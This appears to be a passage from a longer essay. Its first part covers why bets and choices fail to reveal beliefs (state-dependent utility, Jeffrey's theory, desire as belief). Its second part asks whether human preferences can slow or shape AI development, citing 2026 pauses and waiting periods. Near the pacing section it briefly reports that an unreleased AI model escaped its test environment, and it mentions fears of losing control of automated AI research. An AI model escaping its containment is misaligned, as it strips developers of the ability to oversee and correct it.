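2. Use the coin to measure utility. If they are indifferent between £40 for certain and a toss for £100 or nothing, then £40 is halfway between nothing and £100 in utility.
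3. Use those utilities to measure other credences. If they are also indifferent between £40 for certain and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, their credence in rain is 1/2.

Savage's method starts by comparing events. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than if a red ball comes out of an urn presumably thinks rain more likely. If they prefer to bet on rain when 59 of the urn's 100 balls are red, but on red when 61 are, their credence in rain is about 60%.

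Both methods assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whichever event happens. Otherwise, someone might bet on rain because they would enjoy the money more on a wet day.

### When money is worth more in some situations

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a political expert who believes that a candidate will win an election but loathes him so much that she wouldn't care about money if he won. Her bets would mislead anyone who used them to predict the result.

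Suppose she is 80% sure he will win, and that money would be worth only an eighth as much to her if he won as if he lost. If winning £100 has a utility of 1 when he loses, a £100 bet on him has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.1. The same bet against him has an expected utility of 0.2, so she bets against him. An observer who assumed that money was always worth the same to her would conclude that her credence in his victory was only 1/3.

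Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning utility that depends on the actual state of the world as well as on the payoff. It is common. For example, a sick person may value money differently from a healthy one, and studies of insurance routinely allow for that. But it is a problem for anyone trying to infer people's beliefs from their bets.

Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. The economist Robert Aumann, in a letter to Savage, described a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli calls the man Mr Smith and makes him a surgeon, so that Mrs Smith has good reason to want his opinion of her chances.

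Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but would become more cautious about money if she died. A sum of £x has a utility of x to him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on failure, which has a probability of 0.5, or on success combined with a win in a one-in-five draw, which has a probability of 0.1. For a prize of £100 he bets on the combined event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of £9 he bets on failure, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. Savage's axioms don't allow the size of the prize to reverse a preference between bets, so an observer who offered both prizes would notice that his choices violate them.

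If his wife's death would instead make Mr Smith an ascetic who disliked having money, he would rather stake a prize on something impossible than on her death, which violates another of Savage's axioms. But if her death would only halve the value of every sum to him, he would break none of them.

### One set of choices, many probabilities

The general problem takes one line of algebra. Suppose a person's credences in the possible states are p₁, p₂ and so on, and an option gives utilities u₁, u₂ and so on in those states. Take any other credences, q₁, q₂ and so on, as long as none is zero. Then

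p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … = q₁ × (p₁/q₁)u₁ + q₂ × (p₂/q₂)u₂ + …

If we replace each state's probability p with another probability q and multiply the utilities in that state by p/q, every option's expected utility stays the same, and therefore so does every choice.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives an example of a person who never minds which of two prizes they get if an event happens and which they get if it doesn't. By Ramsey's method, their credence in the event is 1/2. But their choices fit a credence of 1/3 equally well if every prize's utility is multiplied by 3/2 when the event happens and by 3/4 when it doesn't. The table gives three options, with prizes in the original units of utility.

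| Option | Expected utility if credence is 1/2 | Expected utility if credence is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 if the event happens, 4 if not | 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7 | 1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 3 = 7 |
| 4 if the event happens, 10 if not | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 10 = 7 | 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 7.5 = 7 |
| 6 either way | 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 6 = 6 | 1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 6 |

The alternative resembles what happens with two currencies. Suppose the prizes are in pounds, and a pound will be worth two dollars if the event happens and one dollar if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a pound is always equally valuable to the person will infer a credence of 1/2, while one who assumes this of a dollar will infer 1/3. The bets alone don't show which assumption is right.

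The usual solution is to assume that prizes are worth the same in every state. That is sensible for a coin toss, since few people value £10 more after heads than after tails, but much less sensible for Mr Smith. In both cases, the assumption, which the economist Edi Karni calls a convention, comes from what we already know about people and not from their choices.

Ramsey's method has the same problem. He required the first event to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care whether it happens. But someone could be neutral about the event and still get more use out of money if it happened. To rule that out, one again has to assume that the value of the prizes doesn't depend on the event.

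### Events the person can influence

The economist Jacques Drèze thought belief and value could be measured apart in one case. He wrote in 1961 that the subjective probability of an event has a precise definition "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". This sounds odd because most researchers who use bets to measure beliefs try to avoid events that the bettor can influence. They call such cases moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a homeowner with too much cover may become careless about fire.

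To see why influence might help, take a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion or argue against it. She can raise the probability of promotion to 3/4 or lower it to 1/4. She argues for whichever outcome makes her bet pay more, but an observer sees only her bets.

Now try to redescribe her beliefs as before. Multiply her utility by a if the employee is promoted and by b if not, and divide the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases:

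- When she argues in favour: 0.75/a + 0.25/b = 1
- When she argues against: 0.25/a + 0.75/b = 1

Both equations hold only if a and b are 1, so no other description fits. If the probability were fixed at 1/2, the only equation would be 0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. One of them is a = 3/2 and b = 3/4, which changes the credence from 1/2 to 1/3.

Baccelli accepts that influence can help in this way but denies that it is necessary. The person has to use different probabilities for different bets, but can do that without influencing anything. For example, someone may think the probability of rain is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and judge each bet by whichever figure makes it look worse. That gives the same two equations. Such a person doesn't follow expected utility theory, however. If someone does follow it and can't influence the event, Baccelli agrees that their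 choices don't reveal their credences.

Even if a person can influence the probability of every outcome, her bets may not be enough to separate her beliefs from her values, though Drèze had thought they would be. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, describes a person who can change the probabilities of three outcomes, A, B and C, but must leave A and C equally likely. Her bets would be the same if A were always a third as likely as C and her utilities were twice as large in A and two-thirds as large in C. For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would become 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45.

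Baccelli's more basic objection is that the manager's bets may show how likely she thinks the promotion is if she argues for it and if she argues against it, but not how likely she thinks it is apart from anything she does. An observer who wants her expert opinion needs to know the latter. All these results also assume that the multipliers a and b are the same for every bet, which choices can't confirm. Drèze himself said that his approach was of no use for events entirely outside a person's influence, such as the weather.

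### Jeffrey's theory leaves even more open

Savage's method asks people to rank gambles that couldn't exist. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that one of them might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, but no coin can determine the weather. Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids this by having people rank propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true, so every event keeps the probability they actually give it. If A and B can't both happen, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities.

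Because this theory uses fewer preferences, it determines probabilities less tightly. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved how much freedom remains. Set the desirability of something already certain at zero, since it isn't news, and choose a number c. The following changes then leave the person's ranking of every proposition the same:

- new probability = old probability × (1 + c × old desirability)
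- new desirability = old desirability ÷ (1 + c × old desirability)

Suppose someone is waiting to hear about a job. She thinks she has an even chance of getting it, and values getting it at +1 and not getting it at −1. The table shows what happens when c is 0.5.

| News | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the job | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | +2/3 |
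| She doesn't get the job | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| She either gets it or doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both descriptions, getting the job ranks first, no news second and not getting it last. Probability times desirability also stays the same, at 0.5 for getting the job and −0.5 for not getting it, so the weighted average is still zero.

The number c can take any value that keeps 1 + c × desirability positive for every proposition. If no proposition has a desirability above 1 or below −1, c can be anything between −1 and 1. Her credence that she will get the job could then be any number between 0 and 1. Only propositions with a desirability of zero, to which she is indifferent, keep the same probability in every description.

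When c is positive, the new description assigns a higher probability to everything she welcomes and a lower one to everything she dreads. It also rates the good things as less good and the bad things as worse. Her preferences therefore can't show whether she is a realist or an optimist who would take disappointment harder. Researchers who study wishful thinking need other evidence to tell the two apart.

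### What would settle the probabilities

In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities become unique again if desirability has no limit in either direction. This means that for any number, however large, some possible news has a desirability above that number and some has a desirability below its negative. Even a tiny change to the probabilities is then impossible. If c were 0.001, for instance, news with desirability −2,000 would get a negative probability. Broome notes that it isn't clear what people's preferences would have to be like to meet this condition. Having no best or worst possible news is not enough.

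Another way is to add evidence. Savage's imaginary gambles help only if one also assumes that prizes are worth the same in every state. It is more direct to ask the person which of two events she thinks is more likely. If the job applicant sincerely says that success and failure are equally likely, c must be 0, and her other probabilities follow. But this works only if she reports what she believes and not what she hopes or fears. The decision theorist Robert Nau thinks there is no alternative. In his view, probability makes sense only as a basic concept that people report in words, without choices to back it up.

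People disagree about what the lack of uniqueness means. Some conclude that neither probability nor utility has any meaning without the other. They suggest that a probability may measure how much someone cares about what happens in a possible situation, rather than being a guess about which situation is real.

Prices in financial markets mix belief and value. Suppose a stock-market crash has a probability of 10%, and investors value a pound twice as much in a crash because they will have less money. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays £1 in a crash should sell for about 18p, because 0.1 × 2 is about 18% of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1. Traders use figures like this 18%, called risk-neutral probabilities, to price other assets. Anyone who took the 18% as a forecast would expect crashes almost twice as often as they happen. Prediction-market prices can mislead in the same way if traders use the market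 as insurance.

Critics think the result is a mathematical curiosity. Any ranking that depends on the ratio of two numbers leaves some freedom in how to choose them, and nothing in the ranking makes one of them a probability. There are also arguments for the rules of probability that appeal only to consistency among beliefs, not to desires.

The critics have the better case about meaning. The applicant's ranking of possible news is only part of the evidence about her, and a belief can be meaningful even if one kind of evidence doesn't reveal it. The finance example also supports the critics, because we need a separate 10% estimate to see that the 18% isn't a forecast. But the result undermines the claim that we can learn what people believe from their choices alone.

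### Whether desire is a kind of belief

Belief and value would be even harder to separate if wanting something were just believing that it would be good. David Lewis, who proposed the Principal Principle, tried to refute this idea in papers from 1988 and 1996. He was defending the view, associated with David Hume, that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, reconstruct the simplest version of his argument. Let A be a proposition and G the proposition that A would be good, and measure desirability from 0 to 1. Lewis combined two assumptions:

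- Desire as belief: the desirability of A always equals the person's credence in G.
- Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable it is.

Together they imply that learning A never changes a rational person's credence in G. But ordinary learning can violate this rule. Suppose a person has a credence of 1/2 that the town will open a new park (A) and 1/2 that opening it would be good (G), and regards the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of A and G is true, which rules out the combination in which both are false.

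Her credence in G rises to 2/3, because G is true in two of the three remaining combinations. But if she then learns that the park will open, two combinations are left, and her credence in G falls to 1/2. If desire were belief in goodness, she would desire the park less after learning that it would open, contrary to Invariance. Lewis concluded that desire can't be belief in goodness.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using, a proposition's desirability is how welcome it would be as news, which depends on what the person already expects. Suppose surviving the day is worth 100 to someone and dying is worth 0. If they think they have an even chance, the news that they will survive is 50 better than what they expect. If they are already 99% sure of surviving, that news is only 1 better, and the news that they will die is 99 worse. As survival becomes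 certain, its desirability in this sense approaches zero. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Symposium* when he says that people desire what they don't already have.

Probability therefore affects desirability here only because of how the theory measures desirability. The desirability of survival still exceeds that of death by 100. The voters in Kay and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changed their opinion of the outcome itself.

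Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a complete description of a possible world would include what is good in that world, so its value couldn't depend on anyone's opinions. He even said that if pain were the only good, a future in which everyone suffered terribly forever would be good, though he gave this possibility almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument works only if these descriptions include claims about their own goodness. Someone who thinks desires follow beliefs about what is good doesn't have to accept such descriptions.

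Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, offer another way to escape the contradiction. Desire as belief and Invariance are consistent as long as what happens and what is good are independent of each other. If they are linked, as in the park example after the friend's report, learning about one naturally changes a person's view of the other, and there is little reason to insist on Invariance. Hájek and Pettit, in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find that the contradiction can also be avoided if what counts as good depends partly on the state of mind of the person judging.

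However, Bradley and Stefánsson don't think that desire is simply belief in goodness. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. Someone could be almost certain that saving Ann would be good and still think saving both would be about twice as desirable. If desirability were credence in goodness, saving both would need a credence of nearly 2. Credences can't exceed 1, so goodness must come in degrees.

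Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a version that allows for this, in which a rational person's desire for something matches how good they expect it to be. Someone who thinks a park is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10 should value it at 7. This version is consistent with decision theory, and people on both sides of the dispute about Hume can accept it.

Even on Broome's proposal, a belief about how good an event would be differs from a belief that it will happen. The person who values the park at 7 may be sure the town will never build it.

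### Describing a person and changing the world

Neither the algebra of state-dependent utility nor Jeffrey's theory gives any reason to think that valuing an event changes its chance. A fair coin lands heads about half the time whether we describe a gambler as having a credence of 1/2 in heads, or as having a credence of 1/3 and valuing money more after heads. Both descriptions fit the same choices by design, so they can't explain a difference in what happens.

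A wrong description can still have consequences if someone acts on it. If Mrs Smith worked out her husband's opinion from his bets and forgot that money would mean less to him without her, she would overestimate his confidence in the operation. She might then agree to surgery she would have refused if she had known what he thought.

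## Whether human preferences can shape the development of AI

People who argue about whether humanity can steer AI often have different things in mind. Preferences might affect whether anyone builds AI that can do all human work, when they build it, who builds it, or what it is like. An argument that works for one of these can fail for the others.

### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear, largely regardless of what people want. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can slow but not keep from reaching the valley floor. In their view, AI that can fully replace human workers is coming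 whatever anyone decides, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

Their first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Inventions also tend to come soon after they become possible. By the founders' estimate, the computing power needed to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

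They also point to isolated civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and Spain had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers.

Barnett and colleagues' last argument is about incentives. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect automation to have this advantage over tools that help workers in almost every job, so a country that refused to automate would fall far behind the rest.

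They accept that people can delay or regulate a technology, or do without it if a substitute works about as well, but they deny that people can give up a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

Barnett and colleagues argue that the outcome would be the same either way because if one company stops, another will take its place. This is a better argument than the idle argument about calling a doctor, which includes no reason why the outcome would be the same. Whether another company would step in depends on facts about the other companies, so evidence can count for or against the claim.

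In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, overlooks this difference when he compares the founders to John Calvin, who believed that God had already decided whom to save but kept preaching. Drago thinks that people who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it, whereas the Mechanize essay ends by advertising jobs for engineers. But someone can believe that a thing will come eventually and still work to make it come sooner, which is what the founders say they want.

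### What repeated invention shows

Simultaneous discoveries show that a single inventor is usually replaceable, but not what would happen if nearly everyone lost interest or objected. Hall and Héroult, for example, independently invented the same process for making aluminium, but both wanted the metal to be cheap, and so did their customers.

Suppose ten groups each have an independent 30% chance of building some technology within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If one group drops out on principle, the chance falls only to 96%. But if a shared objection, or a law that expresses it, cuts each group's chance to 3%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 26%.

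We can't easily learn from the historical record how often that happens, because a list of inventions leaves out whatever was possible but never built.

However, the determinists' case is stronger over longer periods. If ten groups each have a 3% chance of succeeding in every decade, the chance that at least one succeeds within fifty years is 78%. *On Inevitability* (2026) objects that almost anything will happen given enough time, so "inevitable" means little without a number of years. It compares arguing that something will happen eventually, so we may as well do it now, to arguing that we will die someday, so we may as well die today.

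The evidence from isolated civilizations is weaker than it looks. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that they could have used handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of using carts. Determinists could say that people there would eventually have used wheels for transport, but Drago objects that nothing could refute a theory with no time limit.

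Unlike isolated civilizations, AI companies use the same methods at the same time because the same few people keep moving between them, according to *On Inevitability*. When the companies converge, they may be copying each other. The essay counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city and both spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and questions whether something so centralized could be inevitable. Governments would find two large companies easier to regulate than a thousand small ones, but two is a low count. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the leading American companies are a few months apart and the Chinese ones are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If only the two leaders stopped, others would probably catch up within about a year.

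### Incentives come from what people want

The founders' strongest argument is economic, but the incentives it relies on come from people's preferences. Companies expect to profit from AI workers because customers want what those workers would produce, investors want returns, and the law lets companies sell the service. If customers refused to buy it or voters banned it, the incentive would shrink. The founders' claim is better understood as a prediction that some preferences, such as those for cheap goods and military strength, will outweigh others, such as the wish to keep human work valuable.

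That may be right, but it depends on who would gain. *On Inevitability* argues that the wealth from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would do people no good if they lost control of the AI. A company that believed this would have much less reason to race. But it might still race if it expected its rival to, as in the race game between two companies, or if it thought its own AI would be safe.

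Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can help bring it about. An executive who is sure that someone will build it soon has a reason to build it first. *On Inevitability* makes this argument about executives and about officials who worry about China. It adds that the same belief leads people who work on AI safety to look for ways to make superintelligence go well without considering whether to prevent it.

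Drago's best counterexample to the incentive argument is renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues think it was easy to restrain nuclear power because there were substitutes. Drago replies that people can create substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on cost, but governments and investors supported wind and solar power until those could. He hopes that tools that make human workers more productive could compete with full automation in the same way. But renewables took decades to become competitive, and Drago warns that the market for such tools will shrink once AI has replaced many of the people who would buy them.

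### When people have held a technology back

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made an early case for restraint in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace thought many people who feared AI had been too quick to assume that nobody could slow it down. She listed valuable technologies that people had delayed or avoided, including human cloning, nuclear power and many medical treatments. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s until the 2000s, although these bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because winning would bring no benefit if the technology is likely to kill whoever builds it.

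The table compares some of the best-known cases.

| Technology | What held it back | Effect | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' own pause, then safety rules | Months for most work, a few years for some experiments | Few laboratories, mostly with public money |
| Human cloning | Moral objections, laws, danger to the child | No confirmed birth in nearly 30 years | Slow benefits and little demand |
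| Nuclear power in the United States | Cost, weak demand, regulation, fear of accidents | Very little building for decades | Other sources of electricity |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, pressure from allies, cost | Fewer countries and warheads, but no abolition | Governments control them, and they need rare materials |

Recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is the closest precedent for scientists restraining themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health imposed detailed rules on the research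 it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the fears faded. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

The biologists' concern therefore had a more lasting effect on how they did the research than on whether they did it. They could agree on a pause because there were few of them, they knew each other, and hardly anyone had yet invested in the results. AI researchers also warn about their own work, but their employers have vast sums at stake.

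Restraint on cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of babies, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned one. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that cloning would need many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, so we can learn little from one generation without it. That is a fair reply about whether people can give up a technology for good, but it is less persuasive about timing, since a delay of nearly thirty years would be enormous in AI.

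It is hard to tell how much preferences affected the development of nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had risen. Fear of accidents and stricter safety rules added to those costs. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, largely for political reasons, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Countries with much the same knowledge made very different choices, but no country's choice ended nuclear power worldwide.

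Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are a better test than nuclear power, because they have no substitute. Several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But *On Inevitability* points out that Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them too, and neither has any. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Preferences didn't keep nuclear weapons from being built, but they affected which countries have them and how many exist.

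The founders' other examples are failed restraints. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the software spread over the internet anyway. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it, as with encryption software, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which governments can track more easily than software.

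One objection to Grace is that only cautious developers might stop, which would leave AI to the careless. Another is that pausing the training of large models could make later progress more abrupt if chips and methods kept improving in the meantime. A third is that delaying AI would lead to avoidable deaths, as the long wait for a strep A vaccine may have done. Only the first objection is about whether restraint is possible, and an agreement covering every serious developer would resolve it. The other two are about whether restraint is a good idea, and would matter little if nobody could delay AI.

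### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories by September. The letter warned that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

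The letter shows that many of the people building AI want the option to slow down. It also supports part of the determinist case, because the signatories say that competition stops any one company from slowing down by itself. Their remedy is to change the incentives for everyone at once, which the Mechanize essay hardly discusses.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August OpenAI paused training of new frontier models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, that early evidence suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The pause shows that a leading company will slow down when it sees danger. But it was short, since OpenAI had released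 Astra and an upgraded version by November.

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. In November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the company's models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

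A commenter on that post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break and would use its computers for later stages of training instead. Another replied that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up for a pretence. Outsiders don't know what the company would otherwise have done, so they can't be certain how much of the six weeks is a real sacrifice.

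The delay may have only a tiny effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate, from a model built by the AI Futures Project, that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Postponing one model can delay overall progress by much less than the length of the postponement, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Suppose the model would have made research 6% faster, to use an invented figure. Six weeks without it would then set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days.

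The AI Futures Project expects more from waiting periods, in which a company waits for some time after training a new model before using it for AI research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

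| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
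| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because it applies to every new AI model, so the losses add up. They add up slowly because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only a little worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that superintelligence is six generations of AI models away. If all work stopped for 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the model's estimate of 37 days.

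These figures are uncertain, and they agree partly because they come from the same model. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the figures are roughly right, a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, well short of his aim.

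In terms of the two-factor rule, what Anthropic's leaders wanted had a large effect on what Anthropic did, which had a small effect on when powerful AI arrives. The second effect was small because of the measure they chose. Lifland and colleagues would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, or pause the research altogether while trying to negotiate an international agreement. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

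Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what people in his position say. A government is less likely to propose one, and a rival less likely to accept it, if the head of a leading AI company has already ruled it out.

Companies may also find it easier to slow down once they see each other do so. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the calls for guardrails, and Anthropic's delay came three months after OpenAI's. This fits models of pacing in which firms hold back if they can see their rivals doing the same. But each company also had its own reasons, and two delays are too few to show that one encouraged the other.

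### Who builds it

The determinist argument leaves plenty of room for choice about who builds AI. If another company will replace any that stops, one company's decision affects who builds AI more than whether it gets built. Barnett and colleagues accept this when they offer readers a choice between hastening automation and leaving it to others.

Amodei uses similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's place in the race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a numerical example. Suppose Anthropic believes AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Dropping out then looks like a mistake. If Anthropic has an even chance of building it first, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%, if it stays in the race and 60% if it leaves.

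This assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make its rivals more dangerous. If competition makes them hurry enough to lower their own chance of success below 40%, staying in is worse than leaving. At 35%, for example, the overall chance is 57.5%. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks good practices spread as well. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Employees' preferences could plausibly influence an industry this way, although the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company.

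Drago also thinks talented people have unusual power over AI. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, which then reportedly had to raise it by half a billion. If a few people are so hard to replace, their refusal to work on something could slow it down. They will lose this influence if AI takes over the research, as AI companies hope.

People also disagree about who will benefit from automation. Senyakk, in *human agency at stake*, agrees with the Mechanize founders that automation is inevitable, but argues that the distribution of its benefits isn't. A society could use the same robots to enrich their owners or to give everyone more free time. Senyakk thinks most people lack influence over that choice because they don't own the technology, which is a claim about whose preferences count and how they combine.

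### What kind of AI

Barnett and colleagues are least convincing when they claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way", whatever choices people make. We can predict that people will have refrigerators without being able to predict how the refrigerators will work. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, most household refrigerators run on electricity instead of natural gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago, not because electricity was naturally superior.

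Ilija Lichkovski, whose reply to Mechanize prompted Senyakk's, uses printing to make a similar point. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had far less effect there because Chinese needs thousands of characters, while the Latin alphabet needs only a few dozen. Senyakk answers that the world still converged on movable type and then on digital text, which handles Chinese easily. Both can be right, because Lichkovski is describing the intervening centuries and Senyakk is describing the eventual outcome.

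Lichkovski also thinks that a few decisions matter far more than the rest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and declined to report it as an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. His choice shows that people can still decide a great deal about how a technology is used after it has been invented, but it is no evidence that anyone could have prevented the invention of missiles.

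*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, argues that how an inevitable change happens still matters. It says Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. If the transition to AI is equally unavoidable, going faster still leaves people less time to prepare.

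AI developers make many decisions about what their models are like, and the experiments on pretraining text showed that such decisions can change how a model answers. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so other people can try to train the missing skills back in.

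Preferences had a modest effect here. Moonshot accepted a worse score to reduce misuse despite being in a competitive market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incentives dictate every detail. But hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot had strong reasons to keep. A company gives up more by removing a dangerous ability when that ability overlaps more with a profitable one.

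Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on safeguards, careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also says that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic claim more than he argues for it. The criticism is fair, because a risk can depend on choices even if no available choice makes it small.

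The main purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If the extra time achieves that, the delay could reduce the danger without noticeably changing the date. The AI Futures estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only timing, so the delay shouldn't be judged by that estimate alone.

### What the public wants and what the law requires

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to develop more cautiously. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 adults that October, in which 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or nobody should ever develop it, and 5% wanted it developed as fast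 as possible.

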